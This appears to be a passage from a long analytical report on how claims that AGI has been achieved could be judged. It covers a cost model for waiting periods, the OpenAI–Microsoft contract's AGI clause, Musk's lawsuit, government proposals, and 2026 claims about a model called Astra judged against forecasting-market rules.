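The trade-off is easier to see with some numbers, although the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose a company claims to have built AGI, and the claim is true with probability *p*. If it is false, outsiders expose it at a rate of λ per month, so the chance that it survives for *t* months is e^(−λ*t*). The panel waits *t* months and then accepts the claim if nobody has exposed it. Accepting a false claim costs *F*, and each month's delay in accepting a true one costs *D*. The expected cost is then

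(1 − *p*)*F*e^(−λ*t*) + *pDt*.

The first term falls as the panel waits, because false claims have more time to fail. The second term rises. The total is lowest when one more month of waiting would save exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

*t* = (1/λ) ln[λ(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pD*)].

If this comes out negative, the best wait is zero.

For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, the best wait is about 11 months if λ is 0.2, *F* is 20 and *D* is 1. At that value of λ, a false claim lasts five months on average. If each month of delay does four times as much harm, the best wait falls to about four months.

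The length of the waiting period doesn't have to be exact. With *D* at 1, the expected loss is 14 if the panel accepts the claim at once and 4.9 if it waits 11 months. Any wait between 8 and 15 months keeps the expected loss within about 8% of the minimum. The estimate of *D* matters much more. With *D* at 4, waiting a year gives an expected loss of 15.7, which is worse than not waiting.

People who disagree about the claim can still agree on when to stop. At the best wait, the probability that an unexposed claim is true is

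λ*F* / (λ*F* + *D*),

which doesn't depend on *p*. It is 80% when *D* is 1 and 50% when *D* is 4. With *D* at 1, a sceptic who gives the claim a 10% chance would need about 18 months to become that confident, while someone who starts at 60% would need five. A panel could therefore fix the level of confidence in advance and let the length of the wait depend on the evidence.

### Whether outsiders will find the mistake

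The model assumes that false claims steadily come to light, which happens only if outsiders can examine the system. The table shows how the best waiting period changes when outsiders find mistakes faster or slower.

| Average life of a false claim | Best wait if *D* = 1 | Best wait if *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 months | 11 months | 4 months |
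| 10 months | 15 months | 2 months |
| 20 months | 17 months | None |
| 50 months | None | None |

A short wait is enough when mistakes surface quickly. The panel should wait longer when mistakes are harder to find, unless they are so hard to find that waiting would reveal too little to justify the delay. The three test errors took an average of ten months to surface. For that average, the table gives a wait of either 15 months or less than two, depending on how harmful a delay would be.

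In the model, the panel can only choose when to accept a claim that nobody has exposed. It can't refuse one, so a best wait of "none" doesn't mean that the panel should believe the company. If outsiders have no access and the claim has a 30% chance of being true, the sensible response is to refuse it until they get access. If access comes two months after the announcement, the best total wait with *D* at 1 grows from 11 months to 13, because waiting doesn't help until outsiders have access.

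Access alone isn't enough, though. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified was public, and the faults still lasted 18 months. To find them, OpenAI ran its model 64 times on each problem and had at least six engineers review every case in the audit. Most of FrontierMath's problems were private, and OpenAI, which funded the test, had exclusive access to some of them, so fewer people could have noticed the mistakes. A rule might therefore specify how much testing is required as well as how many months must pass, since a company could otherwise complete a year-long waiting period with hardly any testing.

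How quickly flaws are found also changes over time. OpenAI says that flaws in tests are easier to find now because AI models can inspect the problems, and both its audit of SWE-Bench Pro and Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath used AI. If the same is true of flaws in a system, past delays in finding them will overstate how long a panel has to wait. But a more capable system may have failures that are harder to recognise.

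A more serious difficulty is that some false claims may not be exposed during the wait. Suppose that half of them have a flaw that outsiders find in five months on average, and the other half have one that nobody will find for years. No wait shorter than that can raise the panel's confidence in a claim from 30% to more than 46%, because half of the false claims would still be unexposed. A panel that assumed all false claims were exposed at the same steady rate would think it had reached 80% after 11 months, when the right figure was about 43%.

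The model also assumes that outsiders never discredit a true claim. Faulty tests could cause this, as FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified have both marked correct answers as wrong. A panel should therefore check a damaging result as carefully as a flattering one, and the developer should be able to challenge it.

### Forecasters can usually afford to wait

For a forecasting site, the main harm of a slow decision is that people get their scores late. If *D* is only 0.1, the best wait in the example is almost two years. Backdating removes most of the remaining harm.

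A longer waiting period raises the risk that nobody will be left to settle the question. AGI might disrupt the economy or do worse harm, and the site hosting the question might close before the wait ends. If a site has a 5% chance of closing in each month after AGI arrives, it has a 14% chance of closing during a three-month wait and a 46% chance during a one-year wait.

This distorts the forecasts as well as leaving people without scores. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, meaning that it would arrive in 60 of 100 runs of history. If the site closed in half of those 60 runs and stayed open in all the others, it would settle the question as Yes 30 times and No 40 times. AGI would have arrived in only 43% of the settled cases, so she would look overconfident. If she cared only about her score, she should forecast 43%. Readers would then get a figure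 that was too low, because the most disruptive outcomes would never be scored.

A shorter wait reduces the problem, as does giving forecasters an early score that the site can revise if the panel later changes its mind. The site could also name a second organisation to take over, and ask about milestones that should come before any disruption, such as the share of AI research that AI does without human help. AGI might make old questions easier to settle, since it could read every surviving log and test result, but people would have good reason to doubt a system's judgement on whether it was AGI.

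No waiting period, whatever its length, helps if AGI is so disruptive that nobody cares about the score. A forecaster who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone has no selfish reason to report accurately how likely she thinks it is. Her AGI forecasts are hard to reward, so readers may have to judge her by her record on other questions.

### Governments may need to act before the final decision

A government may have more to lose from a delay, because safeguards and inspections may come too late if the system is as capable as the company says. But it shouldn't take drastic steps based only on a launch video.

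The body that declares AGI can avoid choosing a single waiting period by making the declaration in two stages. A provisional declaration would bring in reversible measures, such as tighter security around the model, access for inspectors and reporting of serious incidents. A final declaration would follow a longer examination and could have permanent consequences.

In the earlier example with *D* at 4, the best single decision comes after four months and has an expected cost of 11.1. Suppose instead that the panel can first make a provisional declaration, and that a false one costs 2, a tenth as much as a false final one. Under the formula, the panel should make the provisional declaration immediately. If the temporary measures also reduce the monthly cost of delay from 4 to 1, the panel can spend 11 months on the final decision. The two decisions together then have an expected cost of 6.3.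 This total stays below the expected cost of the single decision as long as a false provisional declaration costs less than about 9.

Epoch AI did something similar with FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, it warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said that most of the flags were probably valid and that corrected scores would follow a human review. A month later, the final figure was 42%. The notice let readers stop relying on the scores straight away, and Epoch AI could easily have withdrawn it if the reviewers had found that the problems were fine. OpenAI's early restrictions on Astra followed much the same pattern.

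A provisional declaration of AGI would be harder to take back than a notice about a mathematics test. Newspapers would probably report that the government had declared AGI, and many readers would miss the word "provisional". Investors might move money, and rival countries might speed up their own programmes. These reactions could raise the example's cost of a false alarm well above 2, perhaps enough to cancel the advantage. A government could reduce them by announcing the measures and its reasons but saving the term "AGI" for the final decision.

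The rule would also need to keep temporary measures from becoming permanent by neglect. A developer has a reason to delay the examination if the measures expire on a fixed date, but the panel has little reason to hurry if they last until it decides. One compromise is to set a date for the final decision and extend the measures only if the developer has withheld access or the panel explains what evidence it still needs. The first date could be four months away, about as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones.

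## What happens when money and legal duties depend on the answer

A government that makes a provisional declaration too early can lift its temporary measures, but two companies that have divided billions of dollars according to a declaration would find it much harder to undo the split. OpenAI and Microsoft ran this risk for almost seven years, under an agreement that would have cut Microsoft's rights once OpenAI built AGI.

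### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. GeekWire reports that Microsoft got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology in return. In a July 2019 post that Willison quotes, OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's definition is almost the same but refers to "systems". Read literally, the contract required one system to do most economically valuable work by itself, so OpenAI couldn't have qualified by counting a coding model,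 a legal model and a robot together. The definition was otherwise as vague as the charter's.

OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for deciding whether the company had built AGI (Fortune, 2024). If it decided that OpenAI had, Microsoft would have lost access to the most valuable model as soon as it arrived, and OpenAI could have sold the model elsewhere or kept it off the market. Accounts differ on how much else Microsoft would have lost. Willison says Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, but a licence limited to pre-AGI technology would presumably have let it keep the older models.

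The size of the board drew criticism. Once a licence depends on the board's finding, its membership matters even if AGI never arrives, though VentureBeat quotes a critic who thought the debate about membership was a distraction because it lent legitimacy to the idea that AGI is possible. OpenAI had also written that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", so the six board members would have to choose the point at which Microsoft's licence stopped.

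Their independence came under strain in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him within days. Microsoft had no board seat, but text messages that GeekWire found in court records show its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, vetting candidates for the new board. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "strong no". Musk's lawyers selected these documents to support his case, so they may be one-sided. But they do show that Microsoft influenced the choice of people who would decide whether it kept its rights.

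### The $100 billion test

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI in 2023, the year Microsoft committed another $10 billion. According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, the agreement said OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion.

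The test makes sense as a financial condition. Microsoft and the other early investors had accepted a limit on their returns, and the test would have kept Microsoft's licence in force until OpenAI could pay them in full. But it is a poor test of general intelligence. A program might pass by trading shares very well, even if it could do nothing else, and a system that could do every job might fail because it cost too much to run.

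The $100 billion figure is also less precise than it looks, because the reported wording refers to an *ability* to generate profits and sets no time limit. A product that earns $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach $100 billion, and one that earns $50 billion a year would take two. OpenAI could argue that both products have the ability, and Microsoft could reply that competitors might wipe out the first one long before it reached the total. Settling that dispute would have required a profit forecast. The full agreement may be clearer, but the companies never published it.

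### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, and a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. According to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, the talks went so badly that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, its largest backer. The title is Nadella's phrase for companies declaring that they have reached an AGI milestone. The Decoder noted the irony of two chief executives playing down the term AGI when their contract relied on it.

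The new agreement of 28 October 2025 allowed OpenAI to restructure. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, received a stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) set out what would happen to each of Microsoft's rights.

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
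|---|---|
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of programming access to the models through its Azure cloud | At AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Licence to models and products, now including models built after AGI | After 2032, whatever the panel decided |

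Microsoft had therefore greatly reduced what it could lose from a finding of AGI. Under the first agreement, such a finding would have cut it off from the technology. Now it would keep the models for years. It would also keep their architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which OpenAI didn't count as research methods.

The published terms use three different triggers. Exclusivity was to last "until AGI", and the revenue share "until the expert panel verifies AGI". A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology applied until AGI was "declared". If OpenAI had declared AGI on 1 March 2027 and the panel had agreed on 1 September, the computing limit would have ended in March and the revenue share in September. Exclusivity could have ended on either date, or in January if the model had existed since then. The published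 summary leaves the exclusivity date unclear, though the contract may settle it.

A six-month gap would have been expensive. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from April 2026. If that revenue were $60 billion a year, an invented figure, each month of the panel's deliberation would have moved $1 billion from OpenAI to Microsoft. OpenAI would therefore have wanted a quick decision and Microsoft a slow one.

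The companies published almost nothing about how the panel would handle such pressure. Besides the members and criteria that The Decoder found missing, they left these points open:

- How the companies would choose the members, and whether someone with shares in either company could serve.
- Whether the panel could test the model itself, or would have to rely on OpenAI's results.
- How long it could take. The dates in 2030 and 2032 limited some of Microsoft's rights but set no deadline for a decision.
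- Whether the losing side could appeal, and how soon OpenAI could try again after a refusal.

One strength of the design was that the panel would have heard from a well-informed opponent, since Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and a strong reason to look for their weaknesses. But the panel could not start an inquiry itself, so if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

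The panel almost certainly never met, because OpenAI had to declare AGI first. In the spring of 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket were still taking bets on whether it would.

### A fixed date instead

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement posted by OpenAI (2026) the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. The definition was still not available to the public. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. According to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

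Two months later the companies changed the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI condition was gone, and the wording strongly supports that conclusion.

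OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI, but it can now sell through Microsoft's cloud rivals. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models. In exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them.

The new terms gave Microsoft about four years and eight months of payments. Under the old ones, the payments would have lasted until a panel verified AGI, which would have taken five years on average if the chance each year was one in five. Ignoring the cap and any growth in revenue, the new terms were better for Microsoft if the yearly chance was above about one in five, and better for OpenAI if it was lower. The companies didn't have to agree on the odds to sign. They also no longer had to agree on what AGI was, so OpenAI's talk of an "AGI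 era" that September had no effect on the payments.

### Musk's request to a court

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, wanted a court rather than the board to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He made the same request about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, although he conceded that it wasn't clear what Q* was (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*).

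His evidence for GPT-4 was a set of exam results and a paper by Microsoft researchers. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test, and had scored 77% on a sommelier exam. The researchers had written that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. This quotation was awkward for his case because a licence that excludes AGI doesn't obviously exclude an incomplete version of it. Good exam results also don't show that a model can do most economically valuable work.

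Musk's criticism of the board as judge was stronger. He argued that the new board lacked expertise in AI and, given Microsoft's influence, had "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, so that AGI would "always be a day away". OpenAI also had a reason to make the finding, since it would have freed its best technology from the licence. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing, and its board might well have preferred never to raise the subject. OpenAI's silence until 2026 fits Musk's prediction, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the board didn't think OpenAI had built AGI.

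No court answered the question. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before any judge ruled on it, and sued again in federal court that August. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) recalled that GPT-4 had been praised as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies that the model hadn't reached AGI. The federal case went to trial in 2026 with Microsoft as a co-defendant. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found in May, after three weeks of testimony, that he had sued too late.

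Unlike a private panel, a court can force companies to hand over documents. The public learned how the 2019 contract defined AGI only because of the litigation. But courts decide only the legal claims in front of them, and they will readily decide a case on whether a deadline was missed if that lets them avoid a harder question. Musk also wasn't a party to Microsoft's licence, so a judge might have refused his request without considering what GPT-4 could do.

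### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter contains another duty that depends on AGI, and this one would apply before anyone had built it. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is meant to prevent a race in which developers have no time for safety precautions. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

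This condition is more specific than the charter's definition of AGI because it includes a probability and a time period. But it doesn't specify who estimates the probability or decides whether the rival is safety-conscious, so OpenAI would presumably do both. A company that thinks it is ahead, or that distrusts its rivals, can always conclude that the condition isn't met.

The meaning of "success" is also unclear when several projects are close. Suppose AGI is 90% certain to arrive within two years and three rivals are equally likely to build it first. If success means building AGI first, each has a 30% chance and OpenAI doesn't have to help any of them, even though the promise was meant to stop exactly this kind of race. If success means building AGI at all, all three might have a greater than 50% chance, and the charter doesn't specify which one OpenAI should help.

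Every six months, an outside panel could estimate each company's chances of reaching AGI, using one definition of AGI. OpenAI could agree in advance to open talks with any qualifying rival whose chances are above 50%. The companies would still need legal advice about cooperating, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

### What governments have proposed

Governments have been more cautious about attaching duties to AGI. The most ambitious proposal comes from an expert panel that Jerome Glenn chaired for the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation. The panel's 2025 report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended four things:

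- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warnings
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for it

The report has no legal force, and most of the institutions it describes don't exist yet. Certification also differs from a declaration of AGI, because an inspector could certify that a model has good security and reliable controls without deciding whether it is AGI. But if only AGI needs a certificate, a developer could avoid inspection by claiming that its system falls just short. The safest fix would be to require certification for every model above some lower threshold, so that developers gain nothing by denying that a system is AGI. The Millennium Project has also discussed national licensing, which would require government approval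 before a system's release and would have the same loophole.

The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes preparing policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI. A vague definition does little harm here because the committee can start planning without deciding that AGI exists, but the same definition would cause far more trouble if it determined which companies needed a licence.

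The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", without using the term AGI. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission decides, and it can also add models below the threshold, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Computing power is a crude measure, because an efficient model can be dangerous with less of it, but developers can measure it without an agreed definition of intelligence.

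### Whether AGI triggers can work

The Microsoft clause is weak evidence that AGI triggers fail in general. It comes from a single contract, nobody ever invoked it, and each version had an obvious fault. The first used a vague standard and let a party with a stake in the result apply it. The second measured profits. The third added outside experts, but the public never learned what they would test or how. Nobody has yet tried a trigger with a published standard, a panel named in advance, guaranteed access to the model and a deadline.

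On the other hand, these were two rich companies with excellent lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and several chances to improve the clause, and they chose to remove it. They may have concluded that a precise test of AGI would lead to disputes that outweighed its benefits. Or OpenAI may simply have traded the clause for the right to work with Amazon, in which case its removal is weak evidence about how well a trigger could work. We can't tell which from the published terms.

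Contracts in other industries also depend on uncertain technical achievements. A large drug company that licenses a medicine from a small one often promises a payment when a regulator approves it. The two firms may disagree about how good the drug is, but the regulator has its own standards, applies them to everyone and would review the drug even if the contract didn't exist. OpenAI and Microsoft had no such body and had to create one for a single dispute. Until some institution assesses AGI claims independently of any contract, other companies with contracts that depend on AGI will have the same problem.

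A fixed date is probably better for payments, since the parties mainly need to know who owes what. It is much less suitable for safety duties. If a law required stronger security from 1 January 2031, a dangerous model might appear three years earlier, or the rule might burden harmless models. For safety duties, lawmakers need a trigger tied to the technology, and a threshold for a dangerous capability, like OpenAI's Critical level, would be easier to apply than one for AGI.

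## The 2026 claims of AGI judged by each rule

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on what he meant by it. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, and he replied that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement. Other people also claimed during 2026 that AGI existed, and some were also free to leave the details vague. A judge would have to establish exactly what each person had claimed before applying any rule.

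### The February claim in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes in the journal Nature. They argued that people don't give each other one decisive test of intelligence, but infer it from evidence that builds up. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence they used:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
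- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They don't think AGI requires superhuman ability, and few people could meet that standard either.

The same evidence may mean different things for a machine and a person. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember a conversation from last week, because human abilities tend to occur together. AI abilities are more uneven, so a medal is weaker evidence of what else a model can do.

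Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their response in Nature. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with good performance on tests. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

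That experiment is good evidence that matching answers can come from different ways of judging. It doesn't show that the models lack general intelligence, since plenty of people are overconfident too. The reply's complaint about unfamiliar situations has also weakened since Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. But success at a set of small games can't resolve Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other complaints, which are that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and need people to set up and correct their work.

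The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant the same thing. A ten-year-old has general intelligence but can't outperform adults at most economically valuable work, so evidence that a model is generally intelligent doesn't necessarily show that it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI existed at least seven months before Astra's launch. But their claim covers the leading models as a group, so a bettor couldn't use it to date AGI's arrival.

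### Opinions, announcements and claims about someone else's model

Jensen Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" on a podcast published on 23 March, according to Noqta's *Jensen Huang Declares 'We Have Achieved AGI,' Sparking Fierce Industry Debate* (2026). The billion-dollar-company definition came from his interviewer. Brockman was more cautious soon afterwards. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying "70 to 80% there" and reports that he expected AGI within the next couple of years.

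By 3 September Brockman had gone further. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." It links the quotation to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but the published transcript doesn't include it, so he may have said it at the press briefing.

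Brockman was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra, or the next one. This is a forecast of public opinion, so it could come true even if Astra isn't AGI. He also said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but that this hadn't happened.

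OpenAI itself claimed less than its president did. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, and The Next Web (2026) adds that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term.

Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, and credited 100,000 Nvidia chips. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000, Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The post didn't mention building a billion-dollar company, the definition of AGI he had accepted in March. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build one, but that this was "a hypothetical" until somebody saw it happen. Huang's September claim therefore lacked evidence even under his March definition.

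The research firm Forrester also declared AGI, but it had published its definition 13 months earlier. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the first of four stages, "competent AGI". According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the firm's analysts looked at learning, collaboration and tool-building. They accepted that the learning they saw lasted only for one session, that collaboration was still unreliable, and that the system would need close human supervision. Most people would probably expect more from AGI. Forrester also gives the label to Anthropic's Claude Fable in the right harness, so its definition doesn't date AGI to Astra's launch.

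| Date in 2026 | Who | Claim | Type of claim | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Chen and colleagues | AI has human-level intelligence | Third party's claim | Three levels of evidence |
| 23 March | Huang | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Personal opinion | The interviewer's |
| 3 September | Brockman | "I do think we're there" | Personal opinion | None |
| 6 September | Huang | "AGI has arrived" | Third party's claim, by a supplier of the developer | None |
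| September | Forrester | AGI is here, but "barely competent" | Third party's claim | Its own, from August 2025 |

No row in the table is a company's announcement that it has built AGI. Brockman's opinion is still some evidence, because he had seen more of Astra than outsiders had, but he would have been tempted to say much the same about a very good model that fell short of AGI. Suppose he had a 90% chance of making the remark if Astra was AGI and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Someone who had put the chance that Astra was AGI at 20% should then raise it to only 27%.

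### The case against Astra

AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. The tests it describes include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do jobs that people are paid to do. Its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't account for.

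According to Diario TI, the comparison separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities with no comparable evidence. AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI, but it didn't find that Astra had failed the missing tests. Under a rule that requires the claimant to prove the case, the gaps would be a reason to withhold the label, while a forecaster would have to estimate how Astra would do.

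The strongest evidence in Astra's favour came from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than human players on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many, according to Live Science. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Gary Marcus objected on 6 September that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might complete one or two of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang surely does, since Nvidia sells AI chips, but that is a reason to look for better evidence rather than to assume he's wrong. Marcus has an interest too, because he has bet against rapid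 progress.

Two Australian academics gave different reasons for doubt in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is close to Chollet's criterion, and anyone with access to Astra can look for examples. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support a judgement. Her objection would apply equally to a much better model, so it is an argument against declaring AGI at all.

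The charter's definition requires evidence about work, and the published results are mixed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows. A system that fails more than half of such workflows does not yet meet even a generous reading of "most economically valuable work".

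GDPval, a test that OpenAI developed, would be more informative because its tasks come from 44 occupations, but the launch results that Live Science discusses don't include OpenAI's score on it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, on which Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position. The lower rank could partly reflect better competitors, and it doesn't measure how often Astra beats a professional. The firm also found that Astra did worse than Sol in customer service support, and better competitors are a less likely explanation for that result.

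Roytburg also looked for signs of AGI in financial markets. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, while shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told her that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be a better signal than share prices. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would bring them near 10%, far above their current level.

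This is good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI. Investors might think that it is and still expect firms to take decades to adapt to it.

Huxiu's commentary goes further, concluding that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a system that had crossed the threshold would end the argument. That reasoning holds only if everyone is arguing about the same threshold. Chen and colleagues could say that models crossed theirs long ago, while someone who requires a machine to make coffee could keep denying that a model without a body is AGI.

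### What happened to the bets and forecasts

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 gave traders the best reason to argue. Statements by an "official representative" count, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, was speaking at the company's own launch. Traders holding "Yes" could argue that "I do think we're there" announced that OpenAI had created AGI. Those holding "No" could reply that he was giving a personal opinion, left the decision to users, and didn't say yes when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration.

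The "No" side has the stronger case. Brockman's remark didn't settle the Polymarket contract at once. The contract still seems to have been open on 7 September, four days after the launch, when Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported what cryptocurrency bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. It isn't clear whether anyone formally asked Polymarket to settle the contract because of the remark.

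The ambiguity affects what the contract is worth. Suppose a trader sees a 10% chance that Polymarket's voters will accept the remark, and an independent 10% chance that OpenAI will make a clear announcement by the deadline of 31 December 2026. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 19 cents to her (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). Nearly half of that, 9 cents, comes from the chance that voters will accept the remark.

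Kalshi's OpenAI contract requires the company to announce that it has attained AGI, so Brockman's personal view probably isn't enough. Nvidia qualifies for the "any company" contract, but Huang's post shouldn't trigger it, because he wrote that AGI had arrived in another firm's model, not that Nvidia had developed it. It isn't clear whether Kalshi's markets team ever considered either statement.

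If Manifold's looser question for 2025 had covered 2026, "Yes" would have had a strong case on 3 September.

A formal announcement from OpenAI seemed unlikely to follow. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

Both Metaculus questions about general AI were still open on 26 October. They date AGI from the announcement of the system that qualifies, so a forecaster who was sure that Astra met the weaker list should have given a date no later than 3 September 2026. The median forecast was a year later, so forecasters as a group put the chance that Astra or an earlier system qualified below 50%.

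### Verdicts and earliest dates

The table applies each rule to Astra. The last column gives the earliest date that could go on record under each rule if the missing evidence favoured Astra.

| Rule | Verdict | Missing evidence | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement contracts | Probably not met | A clear statement by OpenAI that it has built AGI | 3 September 2026 if a platform accepts Brockman's remark, otherwise the day of a formal announcement |
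| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not established | Results for the conversation test and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and proof that the training data contained few SAT papers | 3 September 2026, or arguably 7 August |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Not established | A two-hour test with text, images and audio, and assembly of the model car | The same |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not met, by Marcus's estimate | A panel's finding that AI can do at least eight of the ten | The day the panel finds eight tasks within reach |
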